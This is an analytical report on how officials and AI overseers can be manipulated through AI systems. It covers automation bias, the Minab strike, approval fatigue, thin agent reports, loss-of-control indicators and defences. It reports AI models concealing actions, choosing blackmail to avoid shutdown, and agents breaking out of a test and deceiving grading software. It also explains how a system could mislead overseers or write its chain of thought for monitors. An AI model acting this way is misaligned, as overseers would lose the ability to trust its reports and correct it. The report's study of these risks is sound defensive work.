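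Both groups far more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. Cadets did so in about 44% of the disagreements and the public in about 45%. Cadets were therefore some 11 times as likely to ignore good advice as to follow bad advice. If an official tends to ignore software that contradicts them, a controller can also use that tendency to keep them in a mistaken belief, and may not need to tamper with the software. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overruled it.

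Unlike the public, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Trusting a well-tested system more is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A supplier who exaggerated its testing could apparently influence the cadets more than it could influence people who ignored such claims.

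These experiments probably understate what a skilled controller could do. The errors in the advice were random, whereas a controller would choose errors that fit the target's expectations. The adviser also gave only a label, but a language model can explain its recommendation and answer objections. The experiment by Sabour and colleagues suggests that such conversations can lead people to harmful choices. On the other hand, officials usually have more than ten seconds to decide and can ask colleagues.

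Kahn and colleagues also excluded the harder pictures from their measure of bias, because participants could not check the advice on them. Officials often cannot check an AI tool's output either, such as when they ask for a summary of 200 documents because they have no time to read them.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 people, including 120 children, though other counts differ somewhat. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

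The accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which found that satellite images had shown separate walls and entrances and a playground for years, and that some analysts had noticed, but nobody updated the main targeting database. A letter to the defence secretary, published by the Office of Senator Tim Kaine, refers to reports that one analyst raised doubts as early as 2019 and that the military kept revalidating the target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that the analyst's note went unseen partly because the military's systems were not connected.

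Reports disagree about AI's role in the Minab strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Reports also differ on what Anthropic's Claude did, which reportedly ran inside Maven at the time. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times says it helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

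Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Even if both statements are true, the people who approved the target may have relied too much on the software.

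Others blame the people involved. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls American strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021 that killed dozens of people by mistake.

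The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the targeting platform contained alerts to re-check old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, simple over-reliance on the software is a poor explanation, because people accepted its target but dismissed its warning. They may have cared less about whether the software was right than about how fast they could act. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds. Staff had presumably approved many of these beforehand, but the pace left little time to reconsider them.

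Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone wanted the United States to hit the school, so the case is not reflexive control, but it does expose a weakness that a controller could use. The old entry passed repeated checks because each apparently relied on the same record, and a planted entry could have passed in the same way. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up such errors. A controller would still have to get a false entry into a classified database and predict what officers would do with it, which is much harder than benefiting from an existing mistake.

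### Does AI advice make officials more predictable?

Many officials now consult the same few models. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that congressional offices largely use the same products sold to everyone else, so a slight slant in one model could affect many offices at once. A controller who can't change the model may still benefit from studying it.

One advantage of influencing a minister through a commercial chatbot is that the controller can practise on it first. Few ministers make enough comparable decisions for a controller to test a simulation of them, but anyone can put 40 comparable questions to the chatbot in an afternoon without the minister knowing.

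What this is worth depends on how often the official follows the advice and how well the controller can predict it. In the river example, the attacker's chance of success was 0.2 + 0.6*a*, where *a* is the accuracy of the attacker's prediction. Suppose the defender follows an AI tool 70% of the time and is otherwise as unpredictable as a coin toss. An attacker who predicts the tool's advice with 90% accuracy has

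*a* = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78,

and succeeds about 67% of the time, compared with 50% against a defender who tosses a coin every time. But the tool's advice depends on the defender's own reports as well as on the model. If the attacker hasn't seen those reports and predicts the advice with only 60% accuracy, *a* falls to 0.57 and the chance of success to 54%.

A shared model also changes how well a committee resists manipulation. In the earlier example of three independent members, an attacker who needed all of them to agree succeeded only 34% of the time. If all three simply follow the same tool, which the attacker can predict 70% of the time, they all react the same way, so the attacker's success rate rises to 70% and the unanimity rule adds no protection. Where the attacker needs to fool only one member, the shared tool helps the committee by lowering the attacker's chance from 97%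 to 70%.

The experiments on automation bias suggest that real officials follow advice less faithfully than this, since participants often stuck to their first answer even when the advice was right. There are few models, but their behaviour in the simulated crises depended heavily on the set-up, so a controller who knows which model an aide uses still has to guess how the aide will word the question. Suppliers also replace their models every few months, which makes old observations less useful.

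The risk is therefore probably greatest for routine work on public information. An aide who asks a commercial chatbot to summarize a bill, in the words most people would use, will get roughly the answer the controller got from the same question the day before. When a military staff gives its own system classified reports, the system's answers are harder to predict, unless the controller knows or has planted some of what the reports contain.

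## When the target is a person overseeing an AI system

An overseer makes decisions about the AI system itself, and much of the evidence comes from that system, so a fault in it can also distort the evidence that would reveal the fault. By contrast, a minister who reads an AI tool's summary is usually deciding about something else, such as a port or a bill.

### What an overseer needs

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish oversight from control. Control means preventing failures, either by setting limits beforehand or by stepping in while the system is running. Oversight mostly means finding failures, usually afterwards, so that people can repair the damage or avoid a repeat. For example, an engineer who can halt a delivery robot in the street exercises control, while an auditor who reads its logs a month later exercises oversight. Oversight can prevent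 harm only if it leads to control, because finding a problem doesn't help if nobody can act on it. A person who watches a system and can stop it does both.

A person overseeing an AI system needs to know what the system is doing, and needs enough time to respond, the authority to act, and a way to stop the system that works in practice. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement. A second reviewer can catch what a careless one missed, but extra reviewers won't help if none of them understands the system well enough to recognise the failure.

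One proposed measure of oversight multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. If reviewers look at 50% of a system's actions, notice 40% of the failures among them and correct 90% of those, they correct 18% of all failures (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9). Someone who wants the failures to continue has to reduce only one of these numbers. If reviewers notice 10% of the failures instead of 40%, the share corrected falls to 4.5%, even though they look at as many actions as before and the off switch still works.

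An overseer has too little time to intervene when harm arrives faster than a person can understand the situation and react. The overseer's authority can also be unclear, and *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) lists slow and unclear chains of command among the situations in which it is hard to say how a powerful AI system should behave. An off switch is of little use to an organisation that can't function without the system. An overseer who lacks time, clear authority or a usable off switch may be there only "to check a box", in Manheim and Homewood's phrase.

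Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The loop can fail when information arrives late or distorted, the person deciding freezes, or the intervention comes at the wrong moment. They point out that people can lose control in these ways through AI systems far less capable than a superintelligence, and without the AI gaining control of anything. Reflexive control acts on sensing and deciding, so a working off switch does not protect against it.

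### Outsiders, the system and its training

An outsider may want an overseer to shut down a system that is working properly, or to keep a faulty one running. For example, an enemy might try to make a sound air-defence system look erratic just before an attack, or offer innocent explanations for a fault it has already discovered. Both are ordinary reflexive control applied to an unusual decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear down human reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

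Outsiders can also manipulate an overseer through the AI system. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people tasks to do with AI agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Specialists did worse than others in some tasks. However, the participants were trying to get a job done with the agent's help, whereas a professional overseer is supposed to look for faults.

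People also reject reliable AI systems when no one is manipulating them. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to tell lies from truth with help from a model that was right 90% of the time, but they were right only 76% of the time because they often overruled it. An outsider who wants a system shut down can exploit that distrust, just as one who wants a faulty system kept running can exploit automation bias.

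An AI system with an aim of its own may have a reason to mislead its overseer. *The shutdown problem*, a paper in decision theory, gives the standard argument that agents can achieve many goals better if they keep running, which gives them a reason to prevent a shutdown. Even an ordinary goal, such as meeting a delivery schedule, could provide that reason. In tests, AI models have concealed their actions from their operators (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, 2026) and chosen blackmail to avoid a shutdown (YAC News, *AI now hacks on its own*, 2026).

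Such a system would not have to lie, since it could disclose true facts selectively, as *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes. If it did lie, checking other sources might not expose the lie. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* imagines a lie that six other sources seem to confirm, though all six trace back to the same AI. The post argues that a powerful AI could persuade most people of something slightly crazy, for example that a long-time adviser is secretly undermining them, but could not persuade them that 1 + 1 = 3.

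Protecting the overseer from outsiders can conflict with protecting them from the system. One of Davidson's hard cases involves a compromised human authority. A system that ignored orders from an overseer it judged to be under enemy influence would be useful if the judgment were correct. But a faulty system could make the same judgment about an honest overseer who was trying to stop it.

Training can also produce misleading reports without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer reports that sound finished and confident, training makes such reports more common, whether or not the work is good. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. They warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight affects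 later training. For example, a tired overseer approves bad work, and the next model is trained as if that work were good.

### Is training for approval reflexive control?

On the narrow definition, an AI system's habit of sounding reassuring is not reflexive control, because training does not aim to influence whether a particular engineer stops a particular system. If unplanned habits counted, a hotel receptionist's cheerful tone would count too. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* distinguishes strategic deception from failures of reliability, and a habit of sounding reassuring looks more like a failure of reliability.

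There is a reasonable case that training an AI system on human ratings can amount to reflexive control of its overseer. The decision that training favors is in a sense fixed in advance, because it is always approval. Many developers first train a separate model to predict which answers people will prefer, which is close to what Lefebvre wanted from a controller who could imitate the opponent's reasoning. The ratings then supply the feedback in Chotikul's loop. The overseer still reasons freely, but from grounds the system learned to give because they tend to lead to approval.

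The influence of a system trained for approval is better not described as reflexive control, because no one in the loop wants the overseer to make a particular decision. The distinction matters in practice because someone who suspects an enemy will look for the enemy, and someone who suspects a scheming system may want to withdraw it, but a system trained for approval needs different training.

### A logistics system under attack

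Suppose a country is under missile attack and an AI system is planning the movement of its army's fuel, ammunition and medical supplies. On the second night the system sends six fuel convoys away from the units that need fuel most. The duty officer can switch it off, but staff planning by hand would move supplies far more slowly. The system gives missile damage to a bridge on the direct route as its reason. The map, the convoy positions and the damage reports all reach the officer through the same system.

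The officer thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious fault. Leaving a faulty system on would cause a loss of 100, and stopping a sound one would cause a loss of 30. By the same reasoning as at the port, the officer should stop the system if the chance of a fault is above 30/130, or about 23%.

The damage reports look reassuring, but a faulty system might produce reassuring reports too. If such reports are 1.3 times as likely from a sound system as from a faulty one, they lower the chance of a fault from 30% to 25%, which is still high enough to justify stopping the system. The map and the convoy positions are equally reassuring. If the officer treats them as two more independent pieces of evidence, his or her estimate falls to 16% and the officer leaves the system on. But if all three displays draw on one estimate of the state of the bridge, the map and the positions add no evidence, and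 the figure should have stayed at 25%.

A call to someone outside the system, such as a driver near the bridge, could tell the officer more than any number of screens inside it. Suppose the driver would report an intact bridge 80% of the time if the system is faulty and 10% of the time if it is sound. A report of an intact bridge would then raise the chance of a fault from 25% to 73%, and a report of a damaged one would lower it to 7%.

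The system also forecasts that planning by hand would leave two hospitals without fuel by morning. If the officer believes this and now rates the harm from stopping the system at 60, the threshold for stopping it rises to 60/160, or 37.5%. The officer still thinks there is a 25% chance of a fault but leaves the system on. The forecast may be accurate, but it may also be hard to check, since few people can say how the army would cope without a system it depends on.

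Some of the pressure comes from the officer's own organisation. If the officer stops the system and a hospital runs out of fuel, everyone will know whose decision it was, whereas people may blame the enemy if the officer leaves it on and the units at the front run out. Manheim and Homewood list incentives against raising red flags among the ways oversight fails.

Reaching the driver will take 40 minutes, but the convoys will pass the last turning in 25. If the officer had been told an hour earlier, there would have been time to wait for the driver's answer. If the system lists the diversion in an hourly update instead of raising an alert, the delay can force the officer to decide without that answer, even though every word of the update is true. Monitor's *Čedalje več napadov avtonomnih sistemov umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian report, describes a much longer delay, in which OpenAI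 learned only weeks later that its systems had attacked government servers that summer.

The officer might be able to hold the six convoys where they are and leave everything else running, which would be less disruptive. That works only if someone has built a control for it and the drivers will take orders from a person. With only an on/off switch, the officer has to choose between trusting the system completely and doing without it, though an emergency plan could make doing without it less disruptive.

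The officer cannot tell from the screens whether an enemy has tampered with the damage reports, the system is protecting a delivery target, or its training has favoured explanations that people accept. Suspecting the system more is no safer than suspicion was at the river, because an enemy who knows that the officer stops the system whenever it behaves oddly can stop it by making it behave oddly.

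### Approval fatigue

Most overseers approve small requests all day, and their scrutiny declines as the requests pile up. Antipov's *Человек, контролирующий ИИ?* (2026), published in October 2026 on the Russian site Security Lab, covers this problem under a headline that compares the overseer to a piece of meat that presses "Allow". It reports on the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, which argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". As Antipov notes, they ran no experiment. They applied decades of research on automation to AI agents, starting from an "irony" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails.

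The best figures come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent they describe. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That alone proves little, since most of the requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do object when they have something more substantial to judge, though some of those rejections will be about taste rather than safety.

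Anthropic also had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the usual request, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the company used this result to justify making the check its default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers guarding their own files may refuse more often.

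*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines the content of approval requests. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file's name is unremarkable. The request is accurate, and anyone who judges it on its own will approve what the user ruled out.

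In their experiment, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
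| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but roughly doubled the time each decision took. The benefit of rearranging the facts is less certain. After adjustment, the plausible effect ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers with either of the two fullest displays approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

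These volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the poorest display, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The difference is probably due to the tasks they were given. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had no task other than judging 12 requests, half of them unsafe, while Anthropic's testers were trying to write code and encountered one dangerous command among many harmless ones.

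Real work is much more like the testers' session. Suppose only one request in 100 is unsafe and reviewers behave as they did with the short description. Out of 10,000 requests, they would refuse 45 of the 100 unsafe ones and 825 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About 95% of their refusals would be mistakes, each of which holds up their own work. People who learn from this experience will refuse less often, even if they are neither tired nor lazy.

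A high approval rate can therefore have several causes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions went through on automatic approval, which some users chose to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

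People who approve more of an agent's actions may also supervise it more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped reading every request to watch for the few moments that mattered. But an organisation can't easily tell this from neglect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can review their actions, may continue unnoticed for a long time before anything fails.

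### Confident explanations and incomplete reports

An overseer who does stop to read may still miss what is wrong. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. When the researchers had inserted a contradiction, 69% of people said yes, and when they had inserted an invented detail, 66% did. When they had removed an important step, only 39% noticed. (About 16% also saw an error where there was none.)

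A confident tone made people less likely to spot errors, but it did not make them agree with the model more or say they trusted it more. The tone seems to have worked by making people check less carefully. A survey asking overseers how much they trust a system would miss this effect. However, the study used moral puzzles, which are very different from control-room work, and each participant saw only one example.

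Omissions matter because AI agents' reports leave out so much. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with automatic logs of their actions in 5,851 real sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and someone who read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. Any useful summary has to leave out some details, such as the full list of files an agent opened.

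The reports were no less complete in sessions that later needed human correction. Agents hiding their failures would probably have left more out of those reports, so this is modest evidence against a hidden aim. It also means overseers can't treat a thin report as a warning sign. The further the work departed from the agent's stated plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work, so an overseer who had approved the plan would find the least accurate reports the most familiar.

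The researchers could not establish how often the reports were false. They had another AI model check the claims, but it accepted 37 of the 63 claims in a sample that a human reader of the same logs rejected, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

Better displays can also make overseers overconfident. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors when they read lists of an agent's steps. A new display that linked the steps to the task's requirements made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. This may be because the display marked each confirmed requirement with a green tick, including those it had confirmed by mistake.

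### Warning indicators

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, borrow a method that intelligence services use to warn of attacks. They propose seven indicators that people may be losing control of an AI system:

- **Scheming:** it covertly pursues a goal while appearing to cooperate.
- **Manipulation:** it exploits vulnerable users or its operators.
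- **Deception:** it systematically gives people false beliefs, including by leaving out key information.
- **Self-preservation:** it acts to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised acquisition of resources:** it obtains access, permissions or help that nobody granted.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.
- **Drift:** its behaviour gradually gets worse in use.

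Warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, where the means of control no longer work. At level 1, the indicators appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that agree. Level 3 covers a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, strategic concealment, measurable harm and cases that combine three or more indicators.

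The scale gives officials and engineers a common vocabulary. They seem to need one, because the institute's two tabletop exercises found a large gap in how participants understood the consequences of losing control. But the scale depends on what people have observed, and a system that concealed its behaviour well would leave little to observe. A low level could therefore mean that a system is safe or that its overseers are missing something. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

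The deception indicator also does not distinguish a system with its own aim from one that has learned to write reassuring reports, because both can systematically leave out key information. The levels describe trends over months, so they would help an army decide whether to hand its logistics to an AI system but would be of little use to the duty officer with 25 minutes left.

### Are the tests too contrived?

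Sceptics doubt that AI systems have aims of their own to hide from an overseer. Much of the evidence comes from scenarios that researchers wrote, often with few ways for the model to behave well, and a model given a story about a threatened machine may simply continue it. In a LessWrong discussion titled *why corrigibility is hard and important*, a critic complains that people treated early signs of models protecting their goals as confirmation of a prediction. Later work found that equally capable models often did not protect their goals, which counts against the view that such behaviour follows from capability. In its *AI Loss of Control Risk* summary, the Institute for Security and Technology concedes that "hard evidence of AI's LOC [loss of control] potential does not yet exist".

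The usual reply is that some of this behaviour has appeared without anyone scripting it. Antipov describes how, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test, got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to deceive the software that was grading them. This was still a test, but the test did not call for breaking into another company.

The incident doesn't settle what the agents intended. Kervin (2026), in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, reads it as the pursuit of an assigned task by means nobody had ruled out, which requires no secret aim. The difference may not matter much to an overseer at the time, because a false log is just as misleading whether a system produced it to finish its task or to avoid a shutdown. But the agents were trying to deceive grading software, which is much simpler than leading a person to a chosen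 decision.

Researchers could get better evidence from ordinary use by comparing a system's reports with independent logs, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did, and checking whether the reports' accuracy depends on what the overseer is about to decide. If the reports were reliable about small faults and misleading only when a shutdown was possible, an aim to influence the overseer's decision would become a more plausible explanation than a general habit of reassurance. This would not be conclusive, because training could produce the same pattern if raters had most disliked bad news about serious faults.

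## Defences and what they cost

An official or overseer can interrupt reflexive control by becoming harder to predict, checking the information they receive, making some decisions before anyone is pressing them, or getting evidence about an AI system from other sources. Each defence takes time or money, or reduces openness, and some create a new weakness for a controller to use.

### Making decisions harder to predict

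An agency can keep some information about its officials private. Hiding their biographies probably achieves little, because these are mostly public already. Protecting drafts, rejected options and internal messages is more worthwhile, because they show how an official reasons, and a controller can't get them from speeches.

Keeping officials' records secret makes officials less accountable, because courts, journalists and voters need many of the same records to find out whether an official decided honestly. Secrecy also doesn't suit public bodies that want to be predictable. The US Federal Reserve, for example, publishes its members' interest-rate forecasts so that markets can plan.

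An agency can vary its procedure without hiding anything. Suppose a ministry has five people qualified to review foreign investments and draws one by lot after each file closes. A controller who has prepared for one of them has a 20% chance of facing that person. The ministry will sometimes draw its least experienced reviewer, but this does less harm than randomising the decision itself, which in the river example meant ignoring good scouts. The protection shrinks if all five reviewers ask the same AI tool for a summary.

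### Checking the picture

An official who receives a report on one channel can wait for a second, independent channel to confirm it. If a controller has a 30% chance of forging a report on any one channel, the chance of forging both is 9%. However, the chance of forging exactly one is 42%, and then the channels contradict each other. The contradiction helps a controller who wants delay, so the official also needs a rule for what to do when the channels disagree.

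Officials can authenticate a call by ringing back on a number already on file, which takes a few minutes and defeats most voice cloning. Digital signatures can authenticate documents, as long as the sender's keys are safe. But authentication only establishes who sent a message, so a memo from an aide whom an AI has persuaded will still pass every check.

A second analysis protects against a mistake in the first only if the second analyst starts from the raw evidence and hasn't seen the first conclusion. The repeated reviews of the Minab target apparently failed because they relied on the same old record. A separate analysis roughly doubles the work, and it may not be any better than the first. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outsiders, known as Team B, assess Soviet forces from the same intelligence its own analysts used. Most of the outsiders were known for their hard line on the Soviet Union,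 and many of their conclusions later proved too alarming.

AI tools bought from different suppliers are less independent than they seem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A second supplier is still a good defence against a backdoor, because someone would have to plant it in both products. It helps much less against planted articles, since both tools search the same web.

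### Deciding before the pressure starts

An official can agree on thresholds, deadlines and default actions while there is still time to think. In the port example, someone kept promising that conclusive evidence would arrive the next day, and a sensible official gave up after four days. The port's rules could instead allow one day of waiting, after which the port closes.

If the official is right to be 90% sure that the promise is genuine, this rule has an expected loss of 16, compared with 13.6 for waiting up to four days. If the promise is a trick, the loss is 25 under the rule and 40 with the longer wait. The deadline therefore works like insurance, adding 2.4 to the expected loss if the official's confidence is justified and preventing a loss of 15 if the promise is a trick. It also means the official doesn't have to judge each new excuse, which is when a persuasive caller has the best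 chance of succeeding.

Deadlines make officials harder to stall, but they work poorly for decisions that improve with time. A regulator who must rule on a drug within 30 days, whatever evidence arrives, will sometimes get it wrong. It helps to write down in advance what would justify an extension, such as a named laboratory confirming that a test is under way.

Some military writers would reduce time pressure by giving more of the work to machines. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* that people observe and decide too slowly to keep up with a changing situation. They would have AI systems observe and interpret the situation and carry out orders, within limits that a commander sets and can adjust at any time. The commander would still make the final decision, because the writers think greater speed is not worth a loss of accountability.

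This would give the commander a more recent picture and perhaps more time to think about it. But software would also make up more of the commander's filter. The duty officer in the logistics example was in the same position, with full authority but no way to see the roads except through the system. Murray and colleagues describe a design but report no trial of it. Their proposal would be safer if the commander kept at least one source of information that does not pass through the machines.

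### Evidence that the AI system does not supply

An overseer can learn about an AI system from records kept by separate software, sensors the system can't write to, and people on site. These sources cost money to maintain and usually only confirm what the system has already reported, so they are tempting to cut.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, including its monitoring of chains of thought, the notes in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing.

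A chain of thought is usually more revealing than a final report, but the model still writes it, and a model that learned what its monitors look for could write it with them in mind. A record of network traffic does not have this weakness. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so no one has to assess the model's explanation first.

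Checking every report independently is rarely practical, but random checks can work well against repeated deception. If an overseer verifies a random 10% of a system's reports, a system that files 20 false ones has an 88% chance of being caught at least once. The overseer can announce the policy, because knowing the percentage doesn't help anyone guess which reports the overseer will pick. A single decisive lie would still get through 90% of the time, so the few reports that a shutdown depends on need checking every time.

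An organisation should also rehearse the shutdown. According to the same Japanese report, OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI's *Safety* page also lists Control Room, a tool announced on 9 November 2026 for tracking and stopping AI workloads. These capabilities speed up a shutdown but don't make it easier to decide on one.

A rehearsal can help with that as well, because it shows how much disruption stopping the system actually causes. The duty officer left the logistics system on because of its forecast about the hospitals. If the staff had kept the hospitals supplied during a day of planning by hand in the spring, the officer would have had a reason to doubt the forecast and stop the system. A rehearsal like this means a day of slower deliveries, some grumbling and perhaps a few mistakes.

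### Training, dissent and checking aids

These defences try to change how people think rather than what information they get. Researchers have tested several of them, but seldom on officials and apparently never against an opponent who had studied the person being targeted.

**Training.** "Inoculation" means showing people weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognise it later. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false dichotomies (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, the videos improved recognition of the techniques. In a test on YouTube with 22,632 users, people who saw a video did about 5% better on a question asked within a day.

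The effect can last for months, but apparently only with reminders. Maertens and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, had people play a game in which they produced fake news. The benefit lasted at least three months when the researchers tested players at regular intervals, but was no longer statistically significant after two months without testing. An annual course would therefore leave officials with little protection for most of the year.

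Even if the videos had a lasting effect, they would leave people open to much reflexive control. They teach people to notice emotional language and bad arguments, but a controller can send ten accurate studies in a neutral tone.

*Bias Vs. Bots*, an article on training for military officers, addresses the problem more directly. It proposes adding "cognitive checkpoints" to the Austrian army's planning process, at which officers ask what they are assuming, what else the evidence could mean and who benefits from the decision. One staff member would watch for herd mentality and deference to rank. The article also proposes an exercise of roughly three to four hours in which officers plan an evacuation while receiving accurate reports mixed with fake posts and altered maps. They would decide under time pressure and then review their mistakes.

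The course is a proposal, so it has no results yet. The article warns that asking who benefits can feed existing suspicions, since people often profit from events they did not cause. The course would therefore have officers list several beneficiaries, consider innocent explanations and look for evidence against their theory.

One of its examples shows how hard this would be. In the summer of 2022 Ukraine repeatedly announced an offensive to retake Kherson, in the south, and Russia moved large forces there from other sectors, including Kharkiv in the north-east. Ukraine then attacked near Kharkiv and, by the article's account, retook about 6,000 square kilometres in three days. Taras Berezovets, a former Ukrainian national security adviser, called the Kherson offensive a deception operation.

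A Russian officer at a checkpoint could have asked who would benefit from moving the troops. The move would have benefited Ukraine if the attack came at Kharkiv and Russia if it came at Kherson. The Kherson offensive was also real, and Ukraine eventually retook the city. The officer needed better information about the brigades near Kharkiv, which a list of questions could not have provided.

**Dissent.** Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups that had an assigned critic with groups in which one member really disagreed. The groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions. People may discount an argument when they know someone is only playing a part, so a manager might do better to find a colleague who has doubts and protect that person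 from the consequences of voicing them.

Israel's military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after Egypt and Syria surprised the country in 1973. The unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas surprised Israel. Having an official dissenter doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the dissent, though one failure doesn't prove that the unit was useless over those fifty years.

Structured methods of analysis have a mixed record. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use or not use this technique, which weighs evidence against several explanations. It had mixed effects on confirmation bias and may have made judgments less consistent. The analysts who had learned it also skipped some of the steps, as people in any busy office are likely to do.

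**Checking aids.** Some displays make people think before they see an AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people. One asked people for their own answer first, another made them wait for the advice, and the third showed it only on request. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's reasoning did. But people rated the most effective designs worst, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. The participants were choosing foods in a single online session, so it is unclear whether the effect would last through a month of real work, particularly if staff could switch the feature off.

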